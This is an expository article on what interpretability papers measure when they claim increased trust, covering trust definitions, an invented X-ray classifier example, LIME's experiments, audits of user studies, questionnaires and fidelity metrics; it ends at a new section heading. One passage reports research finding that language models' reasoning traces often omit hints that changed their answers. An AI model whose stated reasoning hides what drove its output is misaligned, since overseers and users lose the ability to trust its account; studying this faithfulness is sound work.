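# What interpretability papers measure when they claim increased trustworthiness

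## Trust, trustworthiness and interpretability

Interpretability researchers try to find out what a trained machine-learning model has learned and why it produces its outputs. They present their results as explanations, which may be a heat map over an image, a short rule, a list of the model's internal features or a passage of text. Trust is one of the most common reasons researchers want explanations. Their papers often introduce a method, show some of the explanations it produces, and conclude that the method makes models more trustworthy.

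A claim of increased trustworthiness can mean that people trust the model more or that the model deserves more trust, and either can be true without the other. Miller (2022), in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*, objects that most studies give participants a trust questionnaire and count a higher score as a success, usually with no way of knowing whether anyone should trust the model. A good explanation of a poor model should lower the score. Many other studies measure something narrower instead of trust: fidelity to the model, robustness to perturbation, agreement with human judgement, simulatability (how well a person can predict the model's outputs) or accuracy on a task.

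### Trust as a willingness to be vulnerable

The usual starting point is a definition from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, based on an expectation that the party will do a particular thing that matters to the person trusting. The definition applies whether or not that person can monitor or control the other party.

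The definition needs both expectation and vulnerability. A boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, but nobody trusts him with bad news. Without vulnerability, what looks like trust may be something else. For example, an employee may cooperate with a colleague she distrusts because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any betrayal, so she has little to lose. Mayer and colleagues also distinguish trust, which is the willingness to take a risk, from the act of taking it.

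Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, apply this distinction to machines. They treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, so an operator can trust an automatic controller but not rely on it, for instance when there is no time to switch it on. They define overtrust as trust that exceeds what the system can do. For example, when the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

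Mayer and colleagues had in mind parties who seem to act with a will of their own. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) adapt the idea to AI because users attribute intentions to AI systems. They add that trust always concerns a specific behaviour that a person may expect of the model, such as correct diagnoses or equal treatment of two groups of applicants. They call this a contract. A person trusts a model to keep a contract if she believes that it can and accepts vulnerability to what it does. The model is trustworthy with respect to that contract if it can in fact keep it. A contract includes the context in which the model is used, since a medical classifier may do well on patients like those in its training data and badly on others.

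### An X-ray classifier at two hospitals

A model's trustworthiness depends heavily on the contract and the context, as an invented example shows. A classifier labels a chest X-ray "pneumonia" if the image contains a small scanner marker and "healthy" if it doesn't. Two hospitals each test it on 500 sick and 500 healthy patients.

| | Sick, marker | Sick, no marker | Healthy, marker | Healthy, no marker | Accuracy |
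|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 450 | 50 | 50 | 450 | 90% |
| Hospital B | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 50% |

The classifier correctly diagnoses sick patients with a marker and healthy patients without one, so it is right about 900 of 1,000 patients at hospital A and 500 of 1,000 at hospital B. If the contract is to be right about nine patients in ten, the classifier is trustworthy at A but not at B. It is untrustworthy at both hospitals if the contract is to diagnose from the state of the lungs, but its accuracy at A does not show this.

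Real models have had related faults. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) recounts a case described by Rich Caruana and colleagues, in which a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia gave patients with asthma a lower risk. Patients with asthma in the data did die less often, because doctors had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have given them less of the care that had lowered their risk.

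### When trust is warranted

People can trust a trustworthy model for reasons unrelated to its trustworthiness. Jacovi and colleagues therefore call a person's trust warranted only if the model's trustworthiness causes it, so that a change in the model's capacity to keep the contract would change the trust. Suppose two radiologists at hospital A trust the X-ray classifier. One has compared its outputs with a long run of confirmed diagnoses, and she would trust it less if the developers replaced it with a worse model. The other trusts it because he likes the polished interface, so he would still trust the replacement. His trust is unwarranted, even though the model works well for him as long as he stays at A.

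Interfaces make a good test case because well-funded projects can afford both a polished interface and a good model, so the two often go together without one causing the other. Jacovi and colleagues cite a study by Marzyeh Ghassemi and others in which an interface could raise doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising their accuracy. The definition also suggests an experiment in which researchers measure trust, make the model better or worse, and measure trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted.

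Miller sets out the combinations in a table.

| | Trustworthy | Not trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| **Trusted** | Warranted trust | Unwarranted trust |
| **Distrusted** | Unwarranted distrust | Warranted distrust |

The table is a simplification, as Miller grants. Its headings place the second radiologist in the top left cell, but the causal definition excludes his trust because it is there only by coincidence. The first radiologist's trust is also a problem if she moves to hospital B and keeps it without checking any cases there. Her trust is based on an evaluation at A, and Jacovi and colleagues point out that such trust is really trust in the evaluation scheme. It is justified only as far as the test cases resemble future cases.

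Explanations can also produce trust. Jacovi and colleagues call this trust "intrinsic" when a person understands how the model reaches its outputs and finds that this matches her own idea of sound reasoning, so a layperson with no view on how to read an X-ray cannot gain it from even a very clear explanation. A radiologist who learned of the classifier's marker rule would rightly lose trust in it. Jacovi and colleagues therefore revise the field's usual motive for interpretability. In their version, interpretability may make a model more trustworthy, raise trust in a trustworthy model, or raise distrust in an untrustworthy one, always with respect to a stated contract. A study that counts only rises in trust would record an accurate explanation of the X-ray classifier as a failure because it lowers the radiologist's trust.

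A model with low accuracy isn't necessarily useless either. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model that is no better than chance overall but is right more often about some groups of applicants. An explanation that reveals this pattern lets a loan officer rely on the model for those groups. At Hospital B, by contrast, half of the patients with a marker are sick, as are half of those without it, so knowing the rule only helps doctors decide to discard the model.

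### Kinds of explanation

A *feature attribution* gives each part of the input a score for its influence on the output. For images, the result is often a heat map, or saliency map. In a common version, the score of pixel $x_i$ is the size of the gradient $\partial f_c(x)/\partial x_i$, where $f_c(x)$ is the model's output for class $c$. This score measures how fast the output would change if the pixel changed slightly. Ideally, a map for the X-ray classifier would be bright over the marker and dark over the lungs. Lipton warns that such maps are local and that moving a single pixel may give a very different map. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, add that attributions show which inputs matter but not what the model computes from them.

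A *surrogate model* is a simpler model that imitates the original. The best-known method, LIME, fits a linear model with few non-zero weights to the original model's behaviour on inputs close to a chosen input. People then read the weights as the explanation. Because the surrogate is a separate model, it is always an open question whether it resembles the original closely enough, and over how wide a region.

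People can read *inherently simple models* directly, so they don't need a separate explanation. *Interpretable Deep Learning* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2021) puts small rule sets, shallow decision trees and sparse linear models in this class. The X-ray classifier uses only one rule, so it would be the simplest of these models if people could see that rule. But Lipton argues that a deep enough tree or a long enough rule list can be harder to understand than a compact neural network. A linear model's weights can also mislead. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes the patients' ages.

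Li and colleagues use "trustworthy" in yet another sense, to describe an explanation algorithm that properly reveals the model's rationale. This is fidelity, a property of explanations. An explanation of the X-ray classifier that was trustworthy in this sense would show that the classifier is not trustworthy in Jacovi and colleagues' sense.

*Sparse autoencoder features* come from inside a neural network. A network's activations, the numbers its layers pass on, are hard to read because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation vector $h$ as a longer vector $z$ in which only a few entries are active, and then rebuilds $h$ from $z$. In the standard form, training minimises the average of

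$$\lVert h - D(z)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1, \qquad z = E(h),$$

where $E$ is the encoder and $D$ the decoder. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, the second penalises activity in $z$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate an entry most strongly and give it a label, such as "French text". A *circuit* goes further and describes how parts of the network combine to produce a behaviour. It is a subgraph of the network's computation, with components or features as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges.

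These methods are attractive because two models with the same outputs can use different mechanisms. Barez and colleagues note that one may depend on robust features and the other on a shortcut. They also caution that many extracted features may be illusory or have no causal role in the network's behaviour, so even a convincing label needs to be tested by an intervention, such as suppressing the feature and checking whether the output changes.

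*Reasoning traces* are the texts that many language models write before they answer. Experiments suggest that these traces can leave out something that changed the answer. They still look more like an account of the model's reasoning than anything else on this list, because they are in ordinary language and proceed in steps. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) put hints into 498 multiple-choice questions for 12 models, over 41,832 runs. When a hint changed the answer, between 39.7% and 89.9% of traces acknowledged the hint, depending on the model. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes faithful traces from valid ones, since a trace can reflect what the model relied on and still contain bad reasoning.

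### From a notion to a number

To study trust, fidelity or importance, researchers have to choose something they can record. The choice is an operationalization, meaning the concrete measurement that stands for an abstract notion in a given study. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, provide an unusually explicit case. They wanted to know which steps of a reasoning trace are important, and they defined the importance of a step as its advantage:

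$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s).$$

Here $s$ is the text so far and $a$ is the next step. $V(s)$ is the probability that the model, continuing from $s$, ends at the answer it originally gave, and $Q(s,a)$ is the same probability after step $a$ is added. Each probability was estimated by having the model continue from that point 50 times. In one geometry problem, the model wrote in two separate steps that it might have made a mistake. The first step did not change the probability, and the second, which uncovered a wrong sign, raised it from about 52% to about 94%. Capable language models given only the text identified the steps that mattered better than a simple baseline did, but fell well short of the best score possible given the noise in the estimates.

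The definition is clear and the result is informative, but advantage is only one way to define importance. $V(s)$ averages over the steps the model might take next. If nearly every continuation contains the same arithmetic, that step has an advantage near zero, even when the solution depends on it. Du and colleagues measure whether a step made a difference, so determining whether it was necessary requires another measurement.

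Other notions cannot be captured by a single measure. Fairness has several formal definitions, such as equal rates of favourable decisions or equal error rates across groups. Jacovi and colleagues observe that each captures an aspect of the social idea, but no model can satisfy them all. Even when the definition is fixed, results can depend on the method of measurement. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 traces gave acknowledgement rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

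Choosing an operationalization is even harder when the purpose is vague, which was Lipton's complaint about the field. He found that researchers wanted interpretability for quite different reasons: trust, clues to causes in the world, models that carry over to new settings, useful information for a human decision-maker, or decisions that are fair and open to challenge. These goals require different evidence, but papers often called a model interpretable without defining the term or specifying which goal it served. Trust was itself ambiguous. If it means confidence in a model's accuracy, measuring accuracy is enough and interpretability has no purpose. If it means being comfortable handing over control, it matters which cases the model gets wrong and whether a person would have got them right.

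Lipton asked authors to choose a definition, state an objective and show that their explanations achieve it. Ten years later, Barez and colleagues find that researchers still often validate their methods by whether the results seem intuitively plausible. They also find that the common assumption that understanding a model makes it safer is largely untested.

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) proposes sorting the evidence by how close it comes to real use. In its "application-grounded" evaluation, real users perform a real task. For the X-ray classifier, radiologists would diagnose patients with and without the system's explanations, and a demanding study would also compare those explanations with ones written by human colleagues. Such studies are slow and expensive, but they test the system on the task it is meant for.

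"Human-grounded" evaluation tests explanations on people but simplifies the task. Laypeople might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation and an input, or work out what change to the input would alter the output. Laypeople cost less to recruit than experts, and the experimenter has more control, but the simplified task differs from real work in a clinic.

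"Functionally-grounded" evaluation involves no people and uses a formal property, such as the depth of a decision tree or the number of non-zero weights, as a proxy for the quality of the explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate when earlier experiments with people have validated the proxy, and they say it is still an open problem which proxies suit which applications. To find out, they propose a large table with real tasks on one axis and methods on the other, where each cell is filled by an evaluation in the application itself, and they concede that this would be expensive. An unvalidated proxy can give the wrong model a good score. The X-ray classifier uses one feature and one rule, so it is close to ideal by tree depth or number of features, but it does no better than chance at hospital B.

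## What papers offer as evidence of trust

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, tests trust more thoroughly than most papers. It distinguishes trusting a prediction, which means being willing to act on it, from trusting a model to behave reasonably once deployed. It reports six experiments, three with simulated users and three with people, but only one included a question about whether participants trusted the model.

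### LIME with simulated users

LIME explains a single prediction with a small linear model $g$. To fit $g$, it deletes random parts of the input, such as words from a product review, records the original model's output each time, and minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2.$$

Here $f$ is the original model, $z$ is an altered input, and $z'$ is a list of ones and zeros that records which parts of the input remain. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ is larger when $z$ is closer to the original input $x$.

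To test whether LIME's explanations were accurate, Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words for any prediction. These models are simple enough to read, so the researchers knew which words mattered, and LIME recovered more than 90% of them. This test measures fidelity to the classifier, so LIME could score just as well on a classifier that relied on worthless words as on one that relied on good ones.

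Another experiment simulated a person who decides whether to trust a prediction. The researchers declared a random quarter of the features untrustworthy, and labelled a prediction untrustworthy if removing those features changed it. The simulated user saw only the explanation. With LIME, the user discounted the untrustworthy words in the explanation and rejected the prediction if the output of LIME's linear model then changed. The user's decisions matched the labels better with LIME than with any of three alternatives, for every model tested.

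The rules somewhat favored LIME. For two of the alternatives, the simulated user rejected a prediction if its explanation contained even one untrustworthy word. One of these alternatives picked ten words at random. Since a quarter of the words were untrustworthy, all ten would be trustworthy only about 6% of the time ($0.75^{10}$). The simulated user therefore had to reject nearly every prediction explained this way, which a real person might not have done.

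The last simulation concerned trust in a whole model. Ribeiro and colleagues added ten artificial words to the reviews so that the words were associated with one class in the training and validation data but not in the test data. They then looked for pairs of models with almost the same validation accuracy but test accuracies at least five percentage points apart. The simulated user picked the model with fewer predictions that depended on artificial words, and identified the better model more often with LIME than with the strongest alternative. But this user could recognise the artificial words. Real people may not know which features are spurious, so the simulations could not show whether explanations would help them.

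### LIME with people

For the experiments with people, Ribeiro and colleagues used two classifiers that sorted texts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". They trained one on posts from internet newsgroups and the other on the same posts after removing many features that would not generalise. The original posts contained misleading clues, such as the word "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. The researchers tested both classifiers on held-out posts and on a new collection of websites about religion.

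| | Accuracy on held-out posts | Accuracy on websites |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned classifier | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Online workers with no expertise in machine learning saw explanations for both classifiers side by side and chose the one they thought would do better in the real world. They usually picked the cleaned classifier, even though the other one had higher accuracy on held-out posts. This is strong evidence because the researchers knew which classifier deserved more trust. But it doesn't show how much the explanations helped, because no group had to choose from the documents alone. Explanations from a simpler baseline also worked well, even though it was much worse than LIME at recovering the words a decision tree used. People may not need a very faithful explanation to notice that a classifier depends on "Posting".

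In a further experiment, workers marked words that the original classifier should ignore, and the researchers retrained it without those words. Ten people produced ten new classifiers, five people then worked on each of those, and a third round brought the total to 250. Each final classifier took about 11 minutes of work across the three rounds, and accuracy on the websites rose. The workers did not know about the websites, so they could not have chosen words to suit them. Here the explanations helped people make a model more trustworthy, as measured by its accuracy.

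In the experiment that did ask participants about trust, Ribeiro and colleagues used a deliberately bad classifier. They trained it to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. The classifier learned to detect snow. Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course saw ten of its predictions, two of them wrong. They said whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same images with LIME's explanations and answered again.

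| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Good explanations lowered the students' trust in a bad classifier, as they should have. The students also had the right reason for their doubts, which makes the result more convincing than a fall in ratings alone. But all 27 students saw the same bad classifier. Without a second group that saw explanations of a good one, the study couldn't show whether trust fell only when the classifier was bad. Some students may have become more sceptical just because they had to answer the same question twice.

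The paper also uses LIME to explain why Inception, a well-known image network, labelled a picture of an acoustic guitar "electric guitar". LIME highlighted the fretboard. Ribeiro and colleagues write that such an explanation "enhances trust in the classifier" because the mistake looks reasonable. They may be right, but they didn't measure whether people who saw this explanation trusted Inception more.

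### How many papers test explanations on people

Several audits have tried to find out how common this is. The largest is *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, by Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025). With a professional librarian, they searched titles and abstracts in Scopus, a database of academic literature, for terms such as "explainable AI" and "interpretable machine learning", and found 18,254 papers. They kept the 253 whose title or abstract also contained a phrase such as "user evaluation", "human experiment" or "end-user feedback". Three people scored each of these by hand, set aside 16 as off topic, and found some form of human study in 128 of the other 237.

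The headline figure is 128 divided by 18,254, or 0.7%. It surprised Suh, who told MIT Lincoln Laboratory that the team had expected 30% or 40%. But the figure depends heavily on the filter. Nobody read the 18,001 papers that the filter rejected, and the calculation counts all of them as having no human study. The list of search terms does not include "study", so the filter would have rejected an abstract that mentioned only a "user study". It would also have rejected one that described an experiment with 40 radiologists.

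Ribeiro and colleagues' paper would also have failed the filter, which requires the word for the test to come after the word for the people. Its abstract has them in the opposite order, mentioning experiments "with human subjects". The paper would not have been among the 18,254 anyway, because "interpretable" or a similar word never appears next to "AI" or "machine learning" in its abstract.

Suh and colleagues reply that even if their search undercounted by a factor of ten, only 7% of papers would have tested their methods on people. The factor of ten is an assumption, and checking a random sample of the rejected papers would have been better. Other audits suggest that a factor of ten may be too small. Suh and colleagues cite a review by Meike Nauta and others of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which one in three offered only anecdotal evidence and one in five evaluated a method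 with users, nearly 30 times the 0.7% that Suh and colleagues found. Leading conferences may differ from the rest of the literature, but probably not by that much.

A more recent count falls between the two. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, collected 617 explainability papers from three major machine-learning conferences (ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR) in 2023 and 2024. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper.

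| Content of the paper | Share of 617 papers |
|---|---|
| Proposes a new explanation method | 77% |
| Claims to evaluate faithfulness | 56% |
| Includes a user study | 11% |
| Defines an objective of explanation formally | 11% |

The model's answers are not fully reliable. Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 of them by hand and agreed with 22 (88%). With so small a sample, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. Errors matter most for the small percentages. If the model wrongly answered "yes" for one paper in ten, those errors could account for most of an 11% result. The audit also left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

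The exact share of papers that test their explanations on people is uncertain, but it is below half in every audit that covers more than one kind of method. The figure of 0.7% is almost certainly too low for the literature as a whole, and 10% to 20% seems a fair estimate for the leading machine-learning conferences.

Human studies can also be weak. Of the 128 that Suh and colleagues found, 13 did not report the number of participants, and some relied on two or three experts. Many recruited college students to judge tools meant for pilots, doctors or security analysts. Some simply asked participants whether they found the method explainable, or compared it with an explanation that contained obvious grammatical or logical errors.

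Many papers without a human study gave a reason for leaving it out. Some described their method as explainable by design, while others had trained their models on data from people or compared their explanations with labels written by people. Suh and colleagues accept that a human study is often unnecessary when scientists use explanations to discover something about the world, because experts can check the discovery directly. Some work on the internals of neural networks doesn't need one either, because it makes claims about mechanisms that researchers can test by intervening on the network. These exceptions don't cover claims about users' trust, which are claims about people.

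In *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, Srinivas (2026) recalls that authors commonly justified new methods by the prospect of "increasing user trust", but that he and his fellow workshop organisers saw very few demonstrations of this. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Twenty had wanted their explanations to enhance trust, and four had run a user study. Fifteen said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation.

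### Trust questionnaires

Researchers who do measure trust usually use a questionnaire. Participants read a series of statements and mark how far they agree with each, often on a scale from one to five or one to seven. The trust score is typically the average:

$$T_{\text{rated}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i,$$

where $r_i$ is the answer to statement $i$ and $k$ is the number of statements.

Many of these questionnaires descend from one that Jiun-Yin Jian and colleagues published in 2000. According to Miller, they were the first to derive such a scale from data, for trust between people as well as trust in machines. Its 12 items range from deceit to reliability and integrity, and the wording mostly suits automated systems such as controllers. Robert Hoffman and colleagues later adapted it for explainable AI and added items from two other scales. Miller points out that their scale still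 measures how much a person trusts a system at one moment. To learn how an explanation affected that trust, researchers have to use the scale in an experiment.

In the simplest such experiment, people see different explanations and then answer a questionnaire. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), participants used an AI system that reviewed computer code and rated their trust on seven items. The average was 3.99 out of 5 with one format of explanation, 3.77 with another, and 3.41 when the system offered little or no explanation. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports a similar effect among 128 people who looked at visual explanations of models. When a language model added a written explanation of the visual one, average trust rose from 3.76 to 4.01 on a five-point scale, and ratings of understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96.

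These differences are evidence of how people respond to explanations. But a rise of a quarter of a point doesn't show whether the models deserved the higher rating, or whether people who felt they understood more actually did. A fluent explanation of a bad model could have the same effect.

Studies that record both opinions and performance sometimes find high trust and confidence without clear evidence of better decisions. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) tested a diagnostic tool with 16 clinicians, who rated their trust in it at 5.18 out of 7 on average. Their confidence in their decisions rose significantly when they used the tool, but their diagnostic accuracy did not improve significantly. With so few clinicians, the study could easily have missed a real improvement in accuracy.

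The paper presents this partly as an advantage because clinicians could check the tool's reasoning against known disease mechanisms, so their confidence would not depend on the model's raw accuracy. Such checks are sensible if they help clinicians notice wrong outputs. Otherwise, their trust is unwarranted because it no longer depends on how good the model is.

### Perceived and demonstrated trust

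Miller objects that researchers seldom know how much trust a model deserves, and that questionnaires measure only *perceived trust*, which is what people report about their own attitude. People show *demonstrated trust* when they rely on a system even though they don't have to.

Miller illustrates demonstrated trust with a "trust fall" experiment by David Miller and others. Participants first watch a machine or work with it. Then, for each of a series of problems, they choose whether to use the machine's answer or find their own. In that research, people's ratings of trust did not match what they did.

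Some measures fall between a rating and a choice. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) had physicians give each case one of three ranks and counted the top rank, for the highest reliance, as trust. It also compared the ranks with the correct answers, which most questionnaire studies cannot do. Physicians trusted a wrong answer in 49 cases with the agentic system and in 67 with a simpler version. This is more useful than an average rating, but physicians could still give a high rank without having to act on the answer.

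Behaviour is also an imperfect measure of trust, since people may lack the time to use a system they trust, or use one they distrust because their employer expects it. Miller considers reliance the better measure of calibrated trust, but he would keep questionnaires, because a tool that people use but say they distrust still has a problem. Ideally, he would combine ratings, interviews and observed reliance.

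### Miller's requirements for a trust study

Miller sets four requirements for studies that measure trust. Participants must perform a task with a measurable outcome. They must knowingly face some risk, because trust requires vulnerability. They must be able to choose whether to rely on the system. The researchers must vary how trustworthy the system is and measure trust at each level.

The husky and wolf experiment meets few of these requirements. The students had nothing to lose, never had to rely on the classifier and saw only one level of model quality. In the newsgroup experiment, participants had to choose between two classifiers, one better than the other. The experiment lacked only an explicit risk, such as a lower payment for the wrong choice.

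Miller describes several designs that satisfy the requirements. In one, each participant gets to know two agents of different quality and sees explanations of both. Researchers can easily create the difference in quality by adding random errors to one agent's decisions. The participant then chooses an agent for each new task without seeing what either would do. If the explanations work, participants should choose the better agent more often than a comparison group does. Tobias Huber and colleagues used this design to test explanations of game-playing agents.

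In another design, each participant sees a single agent and chooses between relying on it and doing the task alone. Aya Hussein and colleagues did something similar with people who supervised swarms of robots, and also asked them about their trust at intervals. Measuring both reliance and reported trust lets researchers estimate how much the agent's quality changes reliance through perceived trust and how much it changes reliance directly.

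Risk is the hardest requirement to meet in a laboratory. Researchers can pay a bonus for good performance, or turn the task into a game in which people lose points. In one of Miller's experiments, participants made a leaderboard and asked to play again without pay. Miller accepts that such stakes are low and warns against drawing conclusions about high-stakes decisions from them. He also says that field studies cannot measure the effect of explanations on trust unless researchers can vary the system's trustworthiness. This seems too strict, because hospitals and companies sometimes replace their models, and researchers could measure trust before and after a replacement whose effect on accuracy they know.

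A good design still needs a good score. Miller also discusses a measure by Philipp Schmidt and Felix Biessmann, who compare a person's answers with the model's answers and with the truth:

$$T = \frac{I(Y_h;Y_a)}{I(Y_h;Y)}.$$

$Y_h$ stands for the person's answers, $Y_a$ for the model's and $Y$ for the correct ones. $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one set of answers reveals about another. For a yes-or-no question with equally common answers, it runs from 0 bits, when the answers are unrelated, to 1 bit, when each set determines the other. The original formula divides both quantities by the time the person took, but the time cancels out. A score above 1 is meant to indicate too much trust, a score below 1 too much distrust, and a score of 1 perfect calibration.

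Hospital A's X-ray classifier is right for 900 of 1,000 patients. Suppose three doctors see its output for every patient.

| Doctor's behaviour | $I(Y_h;Y_a)$ | $I(Y_h;Y)$ | $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every output | 1.00 | 0.53 | 1.88 |
| Accepts all right outputs and half of the wrong ones | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Accepts all right outputs and no wrong ones | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.53 |

The doctor who accepts everything gets a high score, as intended. But the doctor who never makes a mistake appears too distrustful, and the one who accepts 50 wrong outputs appears perfectly calibrated. The formula compares the person's agreement with the model to her agreement with the truth, and these should not be equal when the model makes errors she can detect. Miller acknowledges that the formula measures agreement, which can occur without reliance. Researchers who want to know whether people rely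 on a model in the right cases need to count right and wrong outputs separately, as measures of appropriate reliance do.

### Explainability and accuracy in clinicians' ratings

Many studies depend on ratings of trust, which would matter less if those ratings mostly followed accuracy. In *Social signals dominate clinician trust in medical AI*, Ríos-Díaz (2026) tested whether they do by having 275 Spanish healthcare professionals each evaluate 16 short invented scenarios involving clinical AI. The scenarios varied in three signals about outcomes, such as the system's stated accuracy, and five about how the system worked and how others regarded it.

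| Signal | Effect on trust rating |
|---|---|
| Familiar interface | 0.71 |
| Consensus in the team | 0.64 |
| Explainability | 0.63 |
| Stated accuracy | 0.10 |

Explainability affected the ratings about six times as much as accuracy did. This is a serious problem for anyone who treats higher ratings as evidence of trustworthiness, because a developer could raise them far more by making a system look explainable, or merely familiar, than by making it more accurate.

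The exact ratio deserves less weight because it depends on how much the scenarios vary each signal. A difference between 90% and 95% accuracy, for example, would probably change ratings less than one between 60% and 95%. Ríos-Díaz also reports that the five signals about process and social setting accounted for 80.3% of the total effect, but they would have accounted for 62.5% if all eight signals had been equally strong.

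Other studies give accuracy a larger role. Health professionals interviewed for *The Challenges of AI Applications in Health Care* considered accuracy and reliability the main preconditions of trust, and their trust fell sharply when results were wrong. Patients also seem to care about accuracy. In a survey described by NEJM Clinician, 3,000 US adults imagined that an AI system had diagnosed a rash, and chose which of two versions of the visit they would trust more. Accuracy influenced their choices more than any other attribute, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI* (2026), although the presence of a clinician also made people more likely to choose a visit.

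These results may be compatible, because people can regard accuracy as essential and still respond more strongly to other things when they rate a particular system. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, 79% of clinicians agreed that understanding how AI produces its outputs increases trust, but only 47% agreed that AI provides reliable and accurate insights. Clinicians who doubt the accuracy of AI in general may give little weight to an accuracy figure in a scenario, because they can't check it, whereas an explanation might give them something to examine.

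Vignettes let researchers change one aspect of AI support at a time and avoid the ethical problems of experimenting on real patients, as *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* explains. But a clinician who reads a vignette has no patient to harm. She is also responding to a description of an explainable system, and may react differently to an actual explanation that is long, confusing or plainly wrong. And she can't learn from experience that the system is inaccurate, which is how many people come to distrust the tools they use. The study by Ríos-Díaz is therefore good evidence about first impressions but weaker evidence about trust after months of use.

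Researchers can remove some of these limits. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* describes a pilot study in which participants worked through 21 cases in a row, though the cases were still invented. The researchers made some of the AI's recommendations wrong on purpose. Participants accepted or rejected each one and also rated their trust, so the researchers could compare the ratings with the choices, and both with whether the recommendation was correct.

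### What each measure is about

Papers use all of the measures below to support claims about trust or trustworthiness. Each measure describes the explanation, the model, the person, or the person and the model together. A good score on any of them doesn't rule out a serious fault elsewhere.

| Object | Measure | What researchers record | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Fidelity | How accurately it describes what the model does or computes | The model may work badly |
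| Explanation | Robustness of the explanation | How little it changes when something irrelevant changes | It may be wrong every time |
| Explanation | Human agreement | How closely it matches reasons people would give | The model may use other reasons |
| Model | Accuracy on a task | How often its outputs are right on test cases | Later cases may differ from the test |
| Model | Robustness of the output | How little the output changes when something irrelevant changes | The output may be wrong every time |
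| Person | Perceived trust | Answers to a questionnaire | The model may not deserve the trust |
| Person | Perceived understanding | Ratings of one's own understanding | The person may be mistaken |
| Person and model | Simulatability | How well a person predicts the model's outputs | The outputs may be predictable but wrong |
| Person and model | Demonstrated trust | How often a person chooses to rely on the model | The person may rely on it in the wrong cases |
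| Person and model | Appropriate reliance | How often a person accepts right outputs and rejects wrong ones | Real cases may be harder or riskier |

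## Fidelity to the model

More than half of the conference papers in Moshkovitz and colleagues' audit claimed to evaluate faithfulness, another name for fidelity. Faithfulness can mean that anyone who followed the explanation would give the same answers as the model, or that the explanation describes the computation that produced those answers, which is much harder to achieve.

### Agreement with the model's outputs

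Output agreement is easiest to measure for surrogate models. Researchers run the model $f$ and the surrogate $g$ on the same $n$ inputs and report how often they agree:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\bigl[g(x_i)=f(x_i)\bigr].$$

The bracket counts as 1 when the two outputs match and 0 when they don't.

Suppose someone explains the X-ray classifier with a surrogate that diagnoses every patient correctly from the lungs. At hospital A, the surrogate and the classifier agree on 90% of patients. But the surrogate is wrong about how the classifier works, because the classifier ignores the lungs and uses the marker. They agree so often only because the marker and the disease usually occur together at hospital A. At hospital B, agreement would fall to 50%.

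Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, warn of a related risk that readers will mistake the concepts chosen by a surrogate's builders for the model's own. A radiologist who saw the lung surrogate would probably assume that the classifier had learned something about lungs.

Agreement is also an average, so it can hide rare behaviour. Suppose a bank's model approves loans by income but also rejects everyone from one district. People from the district make up 1% of applicants, and all of them earn enough to qualify. A surrogate that contains only the income rule agrees with the model on 99% of applicants but leaves out the discrimination. In a random sample of 100 applicants, there is a 37% chance ($0.99^{100}$) that nobody comes from the district, in which case the surrogate scores 100%. A surrogate that included the district rule but disagreed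 with the model on 3% of the other applicants would score only about 97%.

An auditor who suspected the district could measure agreement there and find that it was zero. Even without that suspicion, she could list the cases where the surrogate and the model disagree, and that list would be far more useful to her than the score. Among 1,000 applicants there would be about ten such cases, nearly all from that district.

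### Deletion and insertion

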